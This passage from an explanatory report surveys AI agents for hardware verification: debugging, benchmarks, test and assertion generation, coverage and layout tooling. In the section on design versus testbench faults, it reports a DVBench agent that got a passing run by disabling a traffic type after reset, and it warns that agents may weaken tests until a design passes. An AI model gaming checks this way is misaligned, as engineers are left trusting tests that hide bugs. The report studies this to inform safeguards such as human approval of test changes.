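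Grouping failures by text can go wrong in two ways. The four tests that timed out were waiting for items that the queue had lost. They have the same cause as the checksum errors, but two engineers may now investigate it separately. Conversely, two of the 50 checksum errors might come from a fault in the checksum block itself. The team would discover this only if it reran the whole group, not just one test from it, after fixing the queue.

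The recorded signals can give better clues than the log. *VCDiag* (Luu, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) trained classical machine-learning models, not language models, to name the faulty module from a recording of a failed simulation. On a processor with twelve candidate modules, the first guess was right 77% of the time. The top three guesses included the right module 94% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

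The method needs a separate model for each design, trained on 80 to 120 planted bugs per module. Generating the bugs for the processor took about three days. That is reasonable for a design that a team will test for a year, but less so for one whose signals get new names every week. The planted bugs were simple, such as a missing assignment or a wrong width, so the model may do worse on a signal that has the right value one cycle late.

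### Design, testbench or environment?

The licence failures are easy. A model can recognise them from the log and start the tests again without asking anyone.

The checksum errors are harder, because a mismatch between the design and the reference model shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The designer of the queue might argue that the specification forbids the receiver from stalling at that moment, which would make the mismatch a testbench fault. To settle this, a model has to read the specification as well as the code, and the specification may be ambiguous. Letting a model write extra assertions doesn't remove the problem. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) points out that the failure of such an assertion doesn't by itself establish a bug in the design.

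An agent allowed to edit the tests can also get rid of a failure by avoiding the situation that causes it. *DVBench* (2026) describes an agent that was building a testbench for a design known to be correct. The testbench kept reporting errors, and the agent eventually got a passing run by switching off one kind of traffic after a reset. The agent used 253 turns and almost 99 million tokens, but its reference model still gave wrong results at 1,888 of 24,561 points in an independent check. This is one run of one agent, but a team can guard against the problem with little effort by requiring a person to approve any change to the tests.

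### Following the wrong value back

Suppose the engineer suspects the design. The main evidence is now the waveform, a recording of every change in every signal during the simulation. The engineer starts at the wrong checksum and works backwards:

1. The checksum is wrong because one item is missing from the data.
2. The item is missing because the queue never stored it.
3. The queue didn't store it because all 16 slots were full.
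4. The sender sent it anyway because its copy of "ready" was still high.
5. The copy was still high because of the new one-cycle delay.

Each step requires the code, to see which signals determine the current signal, and the waveform, to see what values they had at that moment. A tool can do much of this mechanically. A parser turns the RTL code into a tree, and for any signal, the tool finds its assignments and lists the signals on their right-hand sides.

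*VerilogCoder* (Ho, Ren and Khailany, 2024) gave an agent a tool of this kind. The agent named a wrong output and how many steps to trace back, and the tool returned the relevant lines of code with a table of signal values. The agent solved 74.4% of the problems in VerilogEval v2 without the tool and 94.2% with it, using the same planner both times. The designs were tiny and the agent debugged its code against the same tests that graded it, so the 94.2% is now mostly of historical interest. The gain of about 20 points is still good evidence that tracing helps, because nothing else changed.

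Giving a model the raw waveform works much less well. In ChipBench, Yu and colleagues found that adding the waveform file to a debugging problem improved the results of 8 models and worsened those of 13. The files are over 10 gigabytes for a large block, and the standard format replaces signal names with short codes, so the clock might appear as "!".

*WaveformQA* (Liu, Cummings and Vadlamudi, 2026) measured how well models read waveforms directly. It used recordings of five open-source processors and 360 generated questions with known answers, such as what value an address had the fifth time that two other signals were both high. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 64.7% right. A fifth of the questions came with more data than it could take in at once, and it got about 81% of the rest right. Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors on 68% of questions with the standard format and on 21% when the same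 data came as structured text with full signal names. Accuracy fell as the number of signal changes grew, but the number of signals made little difference.

A model doesn't have to read the waveform, though, if it can search it. Yang, Lobov and Karpati (2026), in *Back to the Future*, convert waveforms into a database with one table of signal names and another of every change and its time. An agent can then ask for each moment at which the sender offered an item while the queue was full, and get an exact list. Yang and colleagues tested this on 4.2 gigabytes of waveforms covering 18,450 signals. Leaving out the clock and the signals that never changed shrank the database from 1,420 to 395 megabytes and made queries about four times faster. (It could also hide a fault, if the fault is that a signal never changes when it should.)

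Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had trouble reading raw waveforms, answered 95.3% of 150 queries correctly in this system. The questions differ from those in WaveformQA, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a database is unsurprisingly better than a language model at counting signal changes. Yang and colleagues conclude that access to data limits waveform debugging more than model ability does. Their test supports this for lookups, which make up most of the test, but it doesn't show whether the model would choose the five lookups that lead from the checksum to the queue.

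Formal verification makes this search easier in one respect, because a failed proof usually comes with a short counterexample. *FVDebug* (2025) turns this counterexample into a graph of causes, so the model doesn't have to process it as plain text.

### Ruling out explanations

Tracing often leaves several suspect signals, since a strange value in one signal may only be the result of a strange value in an earlier one. The engineer needs to find the first wrong value, which requires knowing what the right value would have been. The AIChipBench agents succeeded about twice as often when a detailed reference model gave them this information, but most reference models predict only the outputs.

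*RTLDetective* (Javidnia, Zhang and Koushanfar, 2026) uses a small language model to predict the missing internal values, then tests the predictions in the simulator. For the queue, the model might infer from the specification that the sender's copy of "ready" should have been low in cycle 4,821. The system reruns the simulation with that copy forced low for that one cycle. If the failed check now passes and no earlier check breaks, the system accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it gives the model the new result and the model tries again, up to four times.

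Making the test pass in this experiment isn't enough to identify the cause, because forcing the checksum itself to the right value would also make it pass. The system therefore looks for a signal that differs from its predicted value even though the signals that feed it match theirs. Here, "ready" was correct but its stored copy wasn't, so the fault is in the line that stores the copy.

The test set contained 194 planted bugs in 15 small designs. The system repaired 167 of them, but 113 of the 194 were syntax errors, which a compiler reports anyway. It repaired 61 of the 81 functional bugs, or 75%. The best rival system repaired 56, and the system's own 30-billion-parameter model repaired 29 in a single attempt without tools. In one design, a queue whose two ends run on different clocks, the full system repaired 11 of the 16 bugs and the model alone repaired none.

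The contribution of the forced simulations is less clear. In a separate comparison that allowed up to three repair attempts, the system repaired 66.7% of the functional bugs with them and 59.3% without them, a difference of six bugs. But the full system repaired 71.6% in the main experiment under the same limit, four more bugs than in the comparison, so chance could account for much of the six-bug difference.

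The extra simulations are quick on small designs, where the whole process took just over a minute per bug. But if one run takes eight hours, four rounds take more than a day, unless the engineers can restart the simulation from a saved state shortly before the failure.

### Repairing the fault without causing another

Once the agent knows the cause, it still has to choose a repair. It could remove the delay, but then the signal would again arrive too late to meet timing. It could make the sender pause after every item, which would lose no data but could halve the queue's speed. A better repair is to report "not ready" while one slot is still free, which leaves room for the late item. To choose well, the agent has to know why the designer added the delay, and that information is in the description of the code change, if there is one.

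The engineer then reruns the failing test, the rest of its group and finally the whole regression. These tests can all pass with the bug still present, because the repair may shift the timing so that the receiver no longer stalls at the critical moment. A new test that deliberately stalls the receiver while the queue is full is better evidence, as is an assertion that every item sent eventually comes out. Zheng and colleagues warn that a repair can pass all the available checks without doing everything the design was intended to do.

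A formal tool can make the check stricter. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026) reports a system that uses one to vet each repair to a processor. The system corrected 98% of the planted single-line bugs and 93% of the multi-line cases. It failed on only one multi-line case, which implies there were only about 15.

### From planted bugs to real ones

Researchers like planted bugs because they know the right answer and can produce hundreds of them. But a planted bug is often a small change to a line that used to be correct, while a real one may come from a misunderstanding that affects several files. *FIXME* (Wan, Su and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark that uses planted bugs, covers six verification tasks with 30 problems each. In the debugging task, the model had to repair a faulty module with up to three rounds of feedback from the simulator. GPT-4o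 did best, with a pass rate of 41%, but it dates from 2024, so this result is now out of date.

*HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou et al., 2026) contains 417 real bugs that engineers had fixed in six open-source projects, including OpenTitan. For each bug, an agent received a written report and the project's full code from before the fix, and had up to six hours to repair it. A repair succeeded if it made a test pass that had failed on the old code. GPT-5.4 repaired the most bugs, 70.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 68.1%. These were the models of spring 2026, so current ones would probably do better. The average cost per bug was $1.81 for GPT-5.4 and $0.51 for Opus, which is trivial next to the cost of an engineer's time.

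GPT-5.4 repaired over 90% of the bugs in two small processor cores but only 64% of those in OpenTitan, a complete chip with 1.5 million lines of code. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 repaired just 62.5% of the bugs in Rocket Chip, the smallest project at 47,000 lines. More than 40% of Rocket Chip's bugs concerned configuration or the connections between blocks, where the symptom often appears in a different module from the fault.

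Many of the failed attempts started in the wrong place. In one bug in the Ibex processor, the controller reported an illegal instruction incorrectly. The agents kept editing the controller, but the fault was in the stage that fetches instructions, which had passed on the wrong data. In other cases, agents found the right place but made the wrong repair. On a bug in the XiangShan processor, they found the module that checks dependencies between instructions, but tightened the check on the wrong index. Some repairs were correct but incomplete because they left out a matching change to a configuration file. Cui and colleagues also observed that the Claude models rarely ran a simulation, so the models may have missed errors that a rerun would have caught.

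Agents scored much lower on a second collection of real problems. In *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 511 issues from 114 projects. Claude Code, running the slightly newer Opus 4.7, resolved 38.6%. The scores probably differ because the tasks do. HWE-Bench includes only hardware bugs and gives the agent a rewritten, self-contained report, while this set also includes problems with build scripts and documentation and uses the original reports. The engineers' own fixes were also large, with a median of 63 edited lines across three files. On the easiest issues, which needed one change in one file, Claude Code resolved 54%.

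| Test | Bugs | Success means | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCDiag, processor | Planted | Naming the faulty module first | 77% | June 2025 |
| FIXME, debugging tasks | 30, planted | Repair passes simulation | 41% | July 2025 |
| HWE-Bench | 417, real | Repair passes a test | 71% | April 2026 |
| Phoenix-bench (Zou and colleagues) | 511 real issues | Repair passes new and old tests | 39%, or 84% after seeing the test's log | May 2026 |
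| RTLDetective, functional bugs | 81, planted | Repair passes simulation | 75% | November 2026 |

The 84% comes from an experiment that helps to separate finding a fault from repairing it. In 94 of Claude Code's 314 failures, the agent didn't edit the design or test code at all. In 148 it missed at least one file that the engineers had changed, and in 72 it edited all of those files but got the repair wrong. This suggests that agents mostly fail because they don't find the fault. But when Zou and colleagues told the agent which files to change, its score rose by only 1.4 points. There were 120 new successes and 113 new failures with the hint, though some of these may be ordinary variation between runs. A file can have thousands of lines, so its name is a weak clue to where the fault is.

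Letting the agent read the log of the failed test and revise its repair once raised the score from 38.6% to 84.0%. The log often contained the faulty line and the expected value. The higher score is a generous measure of the agent's ability, because the same test then graded the repair. But the setup is fairly realistic for an overnight regression, where the engineer has the log from the start. The result may still be too optimistic for a large chip, as the queue shows, because the log can point to a wrong checksum several blocks away from the fault.

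HWE-Bench and the issues from 114 projects also leave out the sorting stage, because in each case somebody had already noticed that there was one bug and described it. The fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

### The price of a convincing mistake

Suppose the model incorrectly traces the failure to how the checksum block handles the last word of each transfer. The explanation cites real lines of code and real waveform values, and it points to the place where the symptom appears, which is where the engineer would have looked first. The engineer might spend an afternoon investigating it, whereas obvious nonsense would have taken two minutes to dismiss.

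Whether the model saves time on balance depends on how often it is right and on the cost of its mistakes:

net time saved per failure = h × S − (1 − h) × L

Here h is the share of diagnoses that are right (the hit rate), S is the time a right diagnosis saves, and L is the time a wrong one wastes. S and L should both account for the time needed to read and check the diagnosis. The model breaks even when h = L/(S + L).

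In a hypothetical example, a model diagnoses 70% of failures correctly. If a correct diagnosis saves the engineer two hours and a wrong one wastes one, the engineer saves an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 hours per failure, and the model would save time at any accuracy above 33%. But if its mistakes are convincing enough to waste five hours each, the engineer loses an average of 0.1 hours per failure, and the model would need an accuracy above 71% to save time.

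Testing a diagnosis before showing it to the engineer is therefore valuable. Suppose an automatic rerun confirms 90% of the right diagnoses and 20% of the wrong ones, and the engineer sees only the confirmed ones. For 100 failures, the engineer gets 63 right diagnoses and 6 wrong ones, and debugs the other 31 failures by hand, as before. If each wrong diagnosis wastes five hours, this saves 126 hours and wastes 30, a gain of almost an hour per failure instead of a small loss.

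The benchmarks estimate only h. None of these studies timed engineers to measure S or L, and an average hit rate can be a poor guide to the time saved because failures differ so much. Imagine 100 failures that would take 320 hours to diagnose by hand: 80 easy ones at an hour each and 20 hard ones at 12 hours each. On the easy ones, the model is right 90% of the time, saving half an hour when right and wasting half an hour when wrong. On the hard ones, it is right 30% of the time, saving eight hours when right and wasting four when wrong. It saves a net 32 hours on the easy failures and loses 8 on the hard ones, so a hit rate of 78% saves only 24 hours, or 7.5% of the work. If the model were right on 60% of the hard failures instead, its overall hit rate would rise by six points to 84%, but the saving would quadruple to 96 hours, or 30%.

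## Can AI plan tests, write them and tell when testing is enough?

Verification engineers spend about as much time preparing and running tests as they do debugging. Most of this work produces text or code, so language models should be well suited to it. But bad tests are harder to notice than bad designs, because testing will usually expose a design that loses data eventually, whereas a test that can't detect any bugs will keep passing.

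### One requirement, from specification to coverage

Suppose the specification of the small queue contains the sentence "no item is lost when it is full". The engineer first has to decide what this means. The queue must keep the 16 items it already stores, but it is unclear whether a seventeenth item has to wait or may be discarded. Suppose the architect says that it has to wait.

The engineer then adds the requirement to the test plan, along with the situation to set up, the inputs, the expected result, the moment to look at the outputs and the comparison that would expose a fault. Next comes the testbench. Its test for this requirement could go like this:

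1. Stop the reader and send items numbered 1 to 16.
2. Offer item 17 and keep offering it.
3. Restart the reader.
4. Check that items 1 to 17 come out once each, in order.

An assertion can check part of the requirement for all possible inputs:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
  (count == 16) |-> !ready);
```

On every clock tick outside a reset, the queue's "ready" signal to the sender must be low if the queue holds 16 items. Other assertions have to check that the stored items come out intact.

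Now suppose that whoever wrote the assertion made "count" a four-bit number. Four bits can hold only 0 to 15, so the count goes from 15 back to 0 and never equals 16. The condition before the arrow is never true, so a formal tool reports the assertion as proven even if "ready" is always high. Engineers call such an assertion vacuous, and formal tools can detect it by checking whether the condition can ever occur. *Knowledge Graphs, the Missing Link in Agentic AI-based Formal Verification* (2026) lists 15 vacuous properties across seven designs at the stage where its agents try to improve coverage.

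That check doesn't catch every empty assertion. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4o for an assertion that data written to a queue eventually comes out. Its answer required a read in some later cycle but left out the keyword that makes an endless wait count as a failure. However long the queue holds an item, a read could still come later, so no behaviour can violate the assertion. The benchmark gave it partial credit.

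After the tests run, the coverage report lists the lines of code that never ran and the planned situations that never occurred. The team adds tests for these until somebody decides the testing is sufficient.

### Plans and testbenches

The most complete recent test of this work is *DVBench*, from November 2026. An agent gets a specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs, and must write a feature list, a test plan and a complete testbench in UVM, the industry's standard testbench framework. The 95 designs range from 142 to 22,722 lines of code, and experts prepared ten faulty versions of each. A testbench succeeds only if it accepts the correct design, catches all ten faulty ones and reaches at least 90% on each of four coverage measures. Its reference model must also be correct on every input in a separate set.

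GPT-6 Astra did best, with 20 successes (21%), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 16. These figures understate how useful the testbenches might be as drafts. All of GPT-6 Astra's testbenches compiled, 90 accepted the correct design, and on average they caught 86% of the planted bugs. The agent needed about 16 minutes per task.

The task was harder than real work in that the agents didn't see their coverage results, which engineers rely on to find gaps in their tests. Only 35 of GPT-6 Astra's testbenches met the coverage requirement. But the task was also easier, because the agents could try out their testbenches on a design known to be correct. In a real project the design may be wrong, and an agent that adjusts its tests until the design passes may end up with tests that accept a bug.

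The agents were better at listing what to test than at planning how to test it. On a scale that combines correctness and completeness, the GPT models scored 92% to 95% for their feature lists and 70% to 80% for their test plans. For each behaviour, a plan scored only as well as its weakest part, so a plan that filled the queue but checked the output in the wrong cycle got little credit. Better plans went with more successes overall, but Opus 5.5 scored only 43% for its plans and still succeeded almost as often as the GPT models, so an agent can apparently write good tests without writing down a good plan.

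Of 50 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra in an earlier round, 35 failed mainly because the tests were too weak. On a network filter, for example, the agent tried invalid codes but none that differed from the valid code only in the last bit, so it missed a faulty filter that got that bit wrong. One of the benchmark's planted queue bugs drops an item that equals the previous one. The test with items numbered 1 to 17 would miss this bug because no number repeats. To find such gaps, an engineer has to imagine a plausible mistake and check whether the test would catch it.

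Earlier models did much worse on the separate parts of this work, as the table shows.

| Task | Benchmark | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions from a description | FVEval | 46%, GPT-4o | October 2024 |
| Test inputs | CVDP | 25%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2025 |
| Checkers | CVDP | 11%, o4-mini | June 2025 |
| Assertions | CVDP | 23%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | June 2025 |
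| Reference models in Python | ChipBench | 16%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | February 2026 |
| Reference models | DVBench | 72%, Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 |
| Whole testbench | DVBench | 21%, GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 |

The CVDP figures are for its single-answer problems. Pinckney and colleagues observed that mid-2025 models often couldn't write testbench code that compiled. The jump from 16% to 72% on reference models partly reflects easier conditions. Yu and colleagues gave ChipBench's models no tools, while DVBench's agents could run simulations and compare their reference models with a correct design. Still, the newer result makes the older ones a poor guide to what an agent can do now.

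Access to a company's own tools can also save an agent time. Annapurna Labs reports that an agent took 30 minutes on average to generate a testbench for a mid-size module, and 5 minutes once it could call the in-house tool that lists the necessary source files. This compares an AI agent with another AI agent, not with an engineer, and the goal was a testbench that compiles and runs. The article doesn't report how many bugs the testbenches caught.

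### Assertions

FVEval was an early large test of assertion writing. Its main part uses 79 assertions that experts wrote for queues, counters and similar blocks. The model receives the surrounding test code and a plain-English description, and a formal tool checks whether the model's assertion is logically equivalent to the expert's. GPT-4o's assertions had valid syntax 91% of the time but were equivalent only 46% of the time. Another 13% were stricter or looser than the expert's but may be fair readings of vague descriptions.

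Later systems improved on this by giving the model tools or special training. In *From Language to Logic* (2026), the share of functionally correct assertions rose from 36% to 82% when the model could search the design, analyse its structure and revise its assertions after failed proofs. *ChatSVA* (2026) reports function coverage of 82.5% with specially trained models, against 4% for GPT-4o alone and 21% for GPT-4o in the same workflow. Both the workflow and the training helped, but GPT-4o was two years old by then, so a current general model might come much closer to the specially trained ones.

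Zheng and colleagues distinguish between assertions written from the specification alone and those written with the RTL code at hand. Seeing the code makes it easier for the model to get signal names and timing right, but the model may then copy the design's bugs into its assertions. *From Language to Logic* used a part of FVEval in which the model sees the design code and an assertion counts as correct if the tool can prove it. An assertion that accurately described a bug would therefore also count as correct.

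### Reaching untested behaviour

Random inputs can take a long time to reach the situation a test is meant to check. Suppose that in each cycle the sender offers an item with probability one half, and the reader independently takes one with probability one half if the queue isn't empty. Starting from empty, a queue with N slots then takes 2N² cycles on average to fill, which is 512 cycles for 16 slots but two million for 1,000. A test that stops the reader and sends an item every cycle fills the same queues in 16 and 1,000 cycles.

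A model that can read the code can often work out such a shortcut. In *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* (2026), an agent writes inputs, simulates the design, receives a prioritised list of the points it hasn't covered and tries again. In *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification*, Liu, Lu and colleagues describe a similar system, VerilogReader, which marks the lines that haven't run so the model can work out which inputs would reach them.

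This works well on small designs. Pinckney and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, could already reach nearly 100% coverage on an earlier benchmark for the task. On larger designs, the agent also has to consider how long its tests take to run. In one DVBench task, an agent wrote a test phase of more than 94 million clock cycles, and the simulation timed out.

### Infineon's agents

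The chipmaker Infineon has published a series of systems that cover most of the verification process. In *Saarthi* (2025), one agent turns the specification into a list of properties in plain English. Others write the assertions, run the proofs and use the coverage report to request missing properties. *Hey AI, Generate Me a Hardware Code!* (Gadde, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2025) adds agents that write the design from the same specification. If the agents can't resolve a problem within five rounds, a person steps in.

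The system is known for reaching over 95% coverage on five small open-source designs: a checksum circuit, an error-correcting circuit, a queue and two exercises from VerilogEval. Working alone, its GPT-4o agents reached between 73% and 96%. With human help, coverage rose to between 96% and 100%. The engineers averaged 25 minutes per design on the assertions and another 18 on the design code. For the queue, the agents wrote 20 assertions, and the formal tool returned 11 counterexamples. After an engineer had worked for 20 minutes, there were 13 assertions, and all of them passed.

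The coverage here is formal coverage, which measures how much of the design's code the assertions exercise, not how much of the specification they check. Gadde and colleagues didn't plant bugs to see whether the assertions would catch them, and they compared their system with a single prompt to the model, not with an engineer working without it. The result therefore shows that a little expert help improves the agents' work a lot, but it doesn't show how much time the agents save.

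Infineon's later results on harder designs are lower. In *Saarthi for AGI*, Kumar, Gadde and colleagues (2026) tested six designs, including an in-house automotive block. With GPT-5 and feedback from an engineer, coverage ranged from 62% for a memory scheduler to 95% for the error-correcting circuit. The memory scheduler's specification was only a few lines long, so the agents had little information to work from. Letting the agents continue alone didn't reliably help. On the automotive block, five rounds increased the number of assertions from 59 to 233, but coverage fell from 81% to 73%.

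In *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification*, Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues (2026) added one agent that analyses each piece of uncovered code and another that writes a property for it. With GPT-5, this raised coverage from 70% to 92% for the error-correcting circuit, but only from 46% to 54% for a bus interface.

One of their examples shows how coverage can rise without adding a useful check. The generated assertion requires a stored value c to equal the sum of a and b from the previous cycle. If the agent based the assertion on the uncovered line, which adds a and b, the assertion covers that line but would pass even if the specification called for subtraction.

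### When the design and the tests share a mistake

Gadde and colleagues argue that deriving the design and the assertions from one specification prevents them from diverging. But a disagreement between the two is often how a team discovers that somebody misread the specification.

Suppose an AI model interprets the queue requirement "no item is lost when it is full" as protecting only the 16 items already stored. It writes a queue that discards item 17, a reference model that does the same, and a test that expects 16 items to come out. The design passes with complete coverage, but the finished chip loses data.

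How likely this is depends on how similar the two readers' mistakes are. If each misreads 5% of requirements and their mistakes are independent, both misread only 0.25% of them, and not always in the same way. If the second reader makes the same mistakes as the first, the tests catch none of the 5%. Two sessions with the same model probably fall somewhere in between. An engineer, or a model from another company, is likely to share fewer of the first reader's mistakes, although a badly written sentence can mislead everyone.

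DVBench provides some evidence of such shared errors within a testbench. Of GPT-6 Astra's 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, 26 had a reference model that made mistakes in situations the agent's own tests didn't cover.

The most direct remedy is for someone else to state the requirement independently. Before any code exists, the architect could write down an example in which 17 items go in while the reader is stopped and 17 come out after it restarts. This takes a few minutes and would expose the misreading of the queue. But such examples help only with situations that somebody thought of, and the architect can be wrong too.

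The agent that writes the design cannot weaken the tests if it is not allowed to change them. But a protected test can still be wrong, so engineers need a way to correct it after a review.

Mutation testing measures how good tests are by making small changes to a correct design, such as replacing "and" with "or", and counting how many of the faulty versions the tests reject. This exposes vacuous assertions and missing comparisons. People's tests have plenty of weaknesses too. *ChipArc* (2026) found that CVDP's official tests rejected only 74% of altered designs that behaved differently, and that at least 31 of 448 generated designs that had passed those tests were wrong. Some tests held their inputs steady for several cycles or tried too few random values, and some checks recorded a mismatch without failing the design. *GateTruth* (2026) reports a rejection rate of about 56% for testbenches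 from other public benchmarks. These percentages can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 86%, because the planted bugs differ, but they show that it's unfair to judge AI-written tests as if people's tests were perfect.

However, mutation testing doesn't reveal a misreading shared by the design and its tests. If the queue wrongly discards item 17 and the tests expect it to, they still catch a mutation that makes the queue lose item 5, so they get a good score.

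Formal proof catches rare sequences that tests miss, but it won't catch a misreading of the specification if the assertion contains the same mistake. The assumptions behind a proof can also exclude the situation that matters. If an engineer tells the tool that the sender never offers an item to a full 16-item queue, the tool won't check what happens to item 17.

### Deciding when to stop

Coverage is useful evidence, but it measures which code ran, not whether the testbench checked the result. A testbench that fills a queue without checking the output can run the same lines as one that compares every item. In DVBench, GPT-6 Astra's testbenches met the coverage requirement in 35 of 95 tasks. They caught all ten planted bugs in 25 of those 35 tasks (71%), compared with 28 of the other 60 (47%). In the remaining 10 tasks where they met the requirement, they missed at least one bug.

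The share of situations in the test plan that have been tested reflects the specification more closely than the share of code lines that have been run, but it can reach 100% even if the plan leaves out a situation.

Faults can also survive a long run of tests without failures. If a fault shows up in one random test out of 1,000, the chance that 3,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a design has 20 such faults, the tests will miss one on average. Rarer faults are even more likely to be missed, and customers will run the chip for far longer than the team simulated it.

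DVBench gives a rough idea of how well an agent judges when its testbench is finished, because the agent decides when to submit it. GPT-6 Astra submitted after a quarter of an hour on average, and 75 of its 95 testbenches failed at least one requirement. An agent with access to coverage results and mutation scores would probably be better at deciding when to continue. It could also report to the team which requirements have no test and which recent changes have had little testing.

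Engineers still have to decide what an ambiguous requirement means, judge whether the assumptions in a proof are realistic, and explain the remaining gaps in coverage. In Gadde and colleagues' five designs, most of the code left uncovered was unreachable. A formal tool can prove that no input reaches a line, but an engineer has to decide whether the line is harmless leftover code or part of a function that should work. Someone also has to weigh another week of testing against the chance of a respin, and that decision depends on the cost of a delay as well as on the test results.

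## Can AI run the design tools and help with timing and layout?

A design that passes all its tests can still be too slow or too large. Physical-design engineers run the layout tools, read the reports, change a setting or ask for a change to the code, and run the tools again. The Siemens survey doesn't break down these engineers' time, so it is hard to estimate how many hours a good assistant would save them.

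### One late signal

Suppose the small queue must run at a billion clock cycles per second. Each cycle lasts 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and a signal must arrive 50 picoseconds before the cycle ends to be stored reliably. After layout, the timing tool lists the slowest paths. The worst one carries the receiver's "ready" signal through the queue to the sender.

| Part of the path | Delay (picoseconds) |
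|---|---|
| Storage element in the receiver | 80 |
| Gates in the receiver | 250 |
| Wire from the receiver to the queue | 310 |
| Gates in the queue | 130 |
| Wire from the queue to the sender | 220 |
| Gates in the sender | 80 |
| **Total** | **1,070** |
| **Allowed** | **950** |

The signal is 120 picoseconds late. The engineer first checks that the constraint is right, because some signals, such as a setting that changes only at start-up, don't have to arrive within one cycle. Exempting such a signal takes a minute, but if the exemption is wrong, the chip will fail even though the tool reports that the timing holds.

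This signal does have to arrive on time. Half of its delay is in the wires, so the engineer might first move the three blocks closer together. The code stays the same and the old test results remain valid, but the engineer has to repeat the layout, which takes six hours in this example. The move may also make signals to other blocks late.

A second fix is to rearrange the queue's logic so that "ready" passes through fewer gates. This takes an hour of editing, a few minutes to prove that the new logic behaves the same, and another six-hour layout. It can't solve the problem alone unless it removes nearly all of the 130 picoseconds of delay in the queue.

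The third is to store the signal for a cycle, which splits the path in two and almost certainly fixes the timing. It can also make a full queue lose data, as the earlier example showed. The designer therefore has to add a spare slot and repeat the regression and proofs as well as the layout, which could take two days.

An agent could save calendar time even if its choices were no better than an engineer's. An engineer who starts a six-hour run at nine in the morning can start another at three in the afternoon, but won't read its results until the next day. An agent that works through the night can fit in nearly four runs a day instead of two, though it loses that advantage if it needs twice as many attempts.

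### From a request to a tool run

Wu, He and colleagues (2023) built *ChatEDA*, an early system of this kind, around a version of Llama 2 that they had trained to use design tools. A user might ask for a synthesis run at a certain clock speed, a layout that fills 70% of the available area, and a power estimate after routing. The model splits the request into steps and writes a Python script that runs the layout tool OpenROAD.

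On 50 such requests, judges who didn't know which model had written each answer gave the trained model the top grade 82% of the time and GPT-4 62% of the time. They graded the plans and scripts, not the resulting chips. This matters because a script can run the tools more often than necessary. In one case, the model was asked for the shortest clock period at which a processor would work, and it wrote a loop that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, repeating the whole layout each time. If the answer is 12, the tools run 12 times, whereas repeatedly halving a range from 1 to 16 would take about four runs.

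Later systems give the model the results and let it choose the next step. *MCP4EDA* does this through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for describing a program's functions so that a model can call them. Developers then don't have to write a separate connection for every pairing of model and tool. The system first runs a design through layout with each of nine stock synthesis settings. The model then reads the measured delay and area, consults the synthesis tool's manual and writes a new synthesis script. It usually repeats this three to five times.

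The abstract reports improvements of 15–30% in timing and 10–20% in area, and Youngman and colleagues repeat these figures, but the averages in the paper's results table are 6% and 9%. The table's baseline is the best of the nine stock settings for each design, which is harder to beat than a single default.

Even the 6% average timing gain is doubtful, because one design, a circuit that finds greatest common divisors, appears twice with the same final delay of 1.47 nanoseconds but with baselines of 2.29 and 1.59. Without the row with the slower baseline, the average timing gain falls to about 3%, while the area gain stays at about 10%. No row shows a timing gain between 15% and 30%.

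All the designs were small and used an old 130-nanometre manufacturing process. The experiment does show that feedback helps, because the model made the designs 4% slower than the baseline when it couldn't see the results of its own scripts. But the experiment didn't compare the model with an ordinary search program given the same number of runs, so it is unclear whether the job needs a language model.

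### Knowing the tools

Models are now better at understanding layout problems than at operating the tools. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions and scripts, many of them from real chip projects. GPT-5.5 scored 75% on reading reports and 73% on finding the causes of problems, but it wrote correct scripts for two commercial layout tools only 46% and 42% of the time. In about 92% of the script failures, the models chose the right command but got its arguments wrong.

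Such mistakes often take little time to fix, because a tool usually rejects an invalid argument at once and an agent can try again. A valid argument with the wrong value is worse, since it may waste a whole run. Scripts for commercial tools are also rarely public, so models are trained on few examples. A company with years of its own scripts can supply more, as NVIDIA did for ChipNeMo.

In *OpenLayout*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much manuals and expert advice improve an AI model's success rate. On single steps in one commercial tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 19% of the time on its first attempt. That rose to 60% with a search of the manuals, and to 80% with a group of agents and files of experts' scripts and advice. The paper's headline figure of 84% allows five attempts. The same team wrote the advice and the test, so the advice may suit this test unusually well.

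The system also took ten designs, from 176 to nearly 1.5 million cells, through layout on a 28-nanometre process. It used the tools an average of 53 times per design. Nine designs met their timing targets, and seven had no remaining violations of the factory's layout rules. The three largest still had between 19 and 125 violations each, and the system didn't check whether the layouts matched their circuits. When the model had only the manuals, without experts' written advice, it failed at the initial setup on seven of the ten designs. Getting past setup on most designs therefore depended on that advice, which somebody has to write and keep current.

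### Repairing timing

Fixing a signal like the late "ready" often requires changing the RTL code. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 small designs that were too slow, along with the timing reports from their finished layouts. The agents could edit the code, check that it still behaved correctly and run a limited number of quick timing estimates, but only the final grading included a full layout. An agent using GPT-5.4 fixed the timing in 16 of the 30 designs. For seven of the 30, none of the eight models tested fixed the timing.

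The quick estimates misled some agents. Designs that seemed fast enough before layout were often too slow afterwards. A team that relied on such estimates would save hours on each attempt but accept some bad repairs.

In 47% of the failures, the agent missed a larger change to the circuit's structure. One design, for example, adds four numbers in a single clock cycle. Only GPT-5.4 fixed it, by moving the storage elements into the middle of the sum so that the circuit adds two pairs in one cycle and combines the results in the next. A failed attempt left the whole sum in one cycle and missed the timing target by 1.73 nanoseconds.

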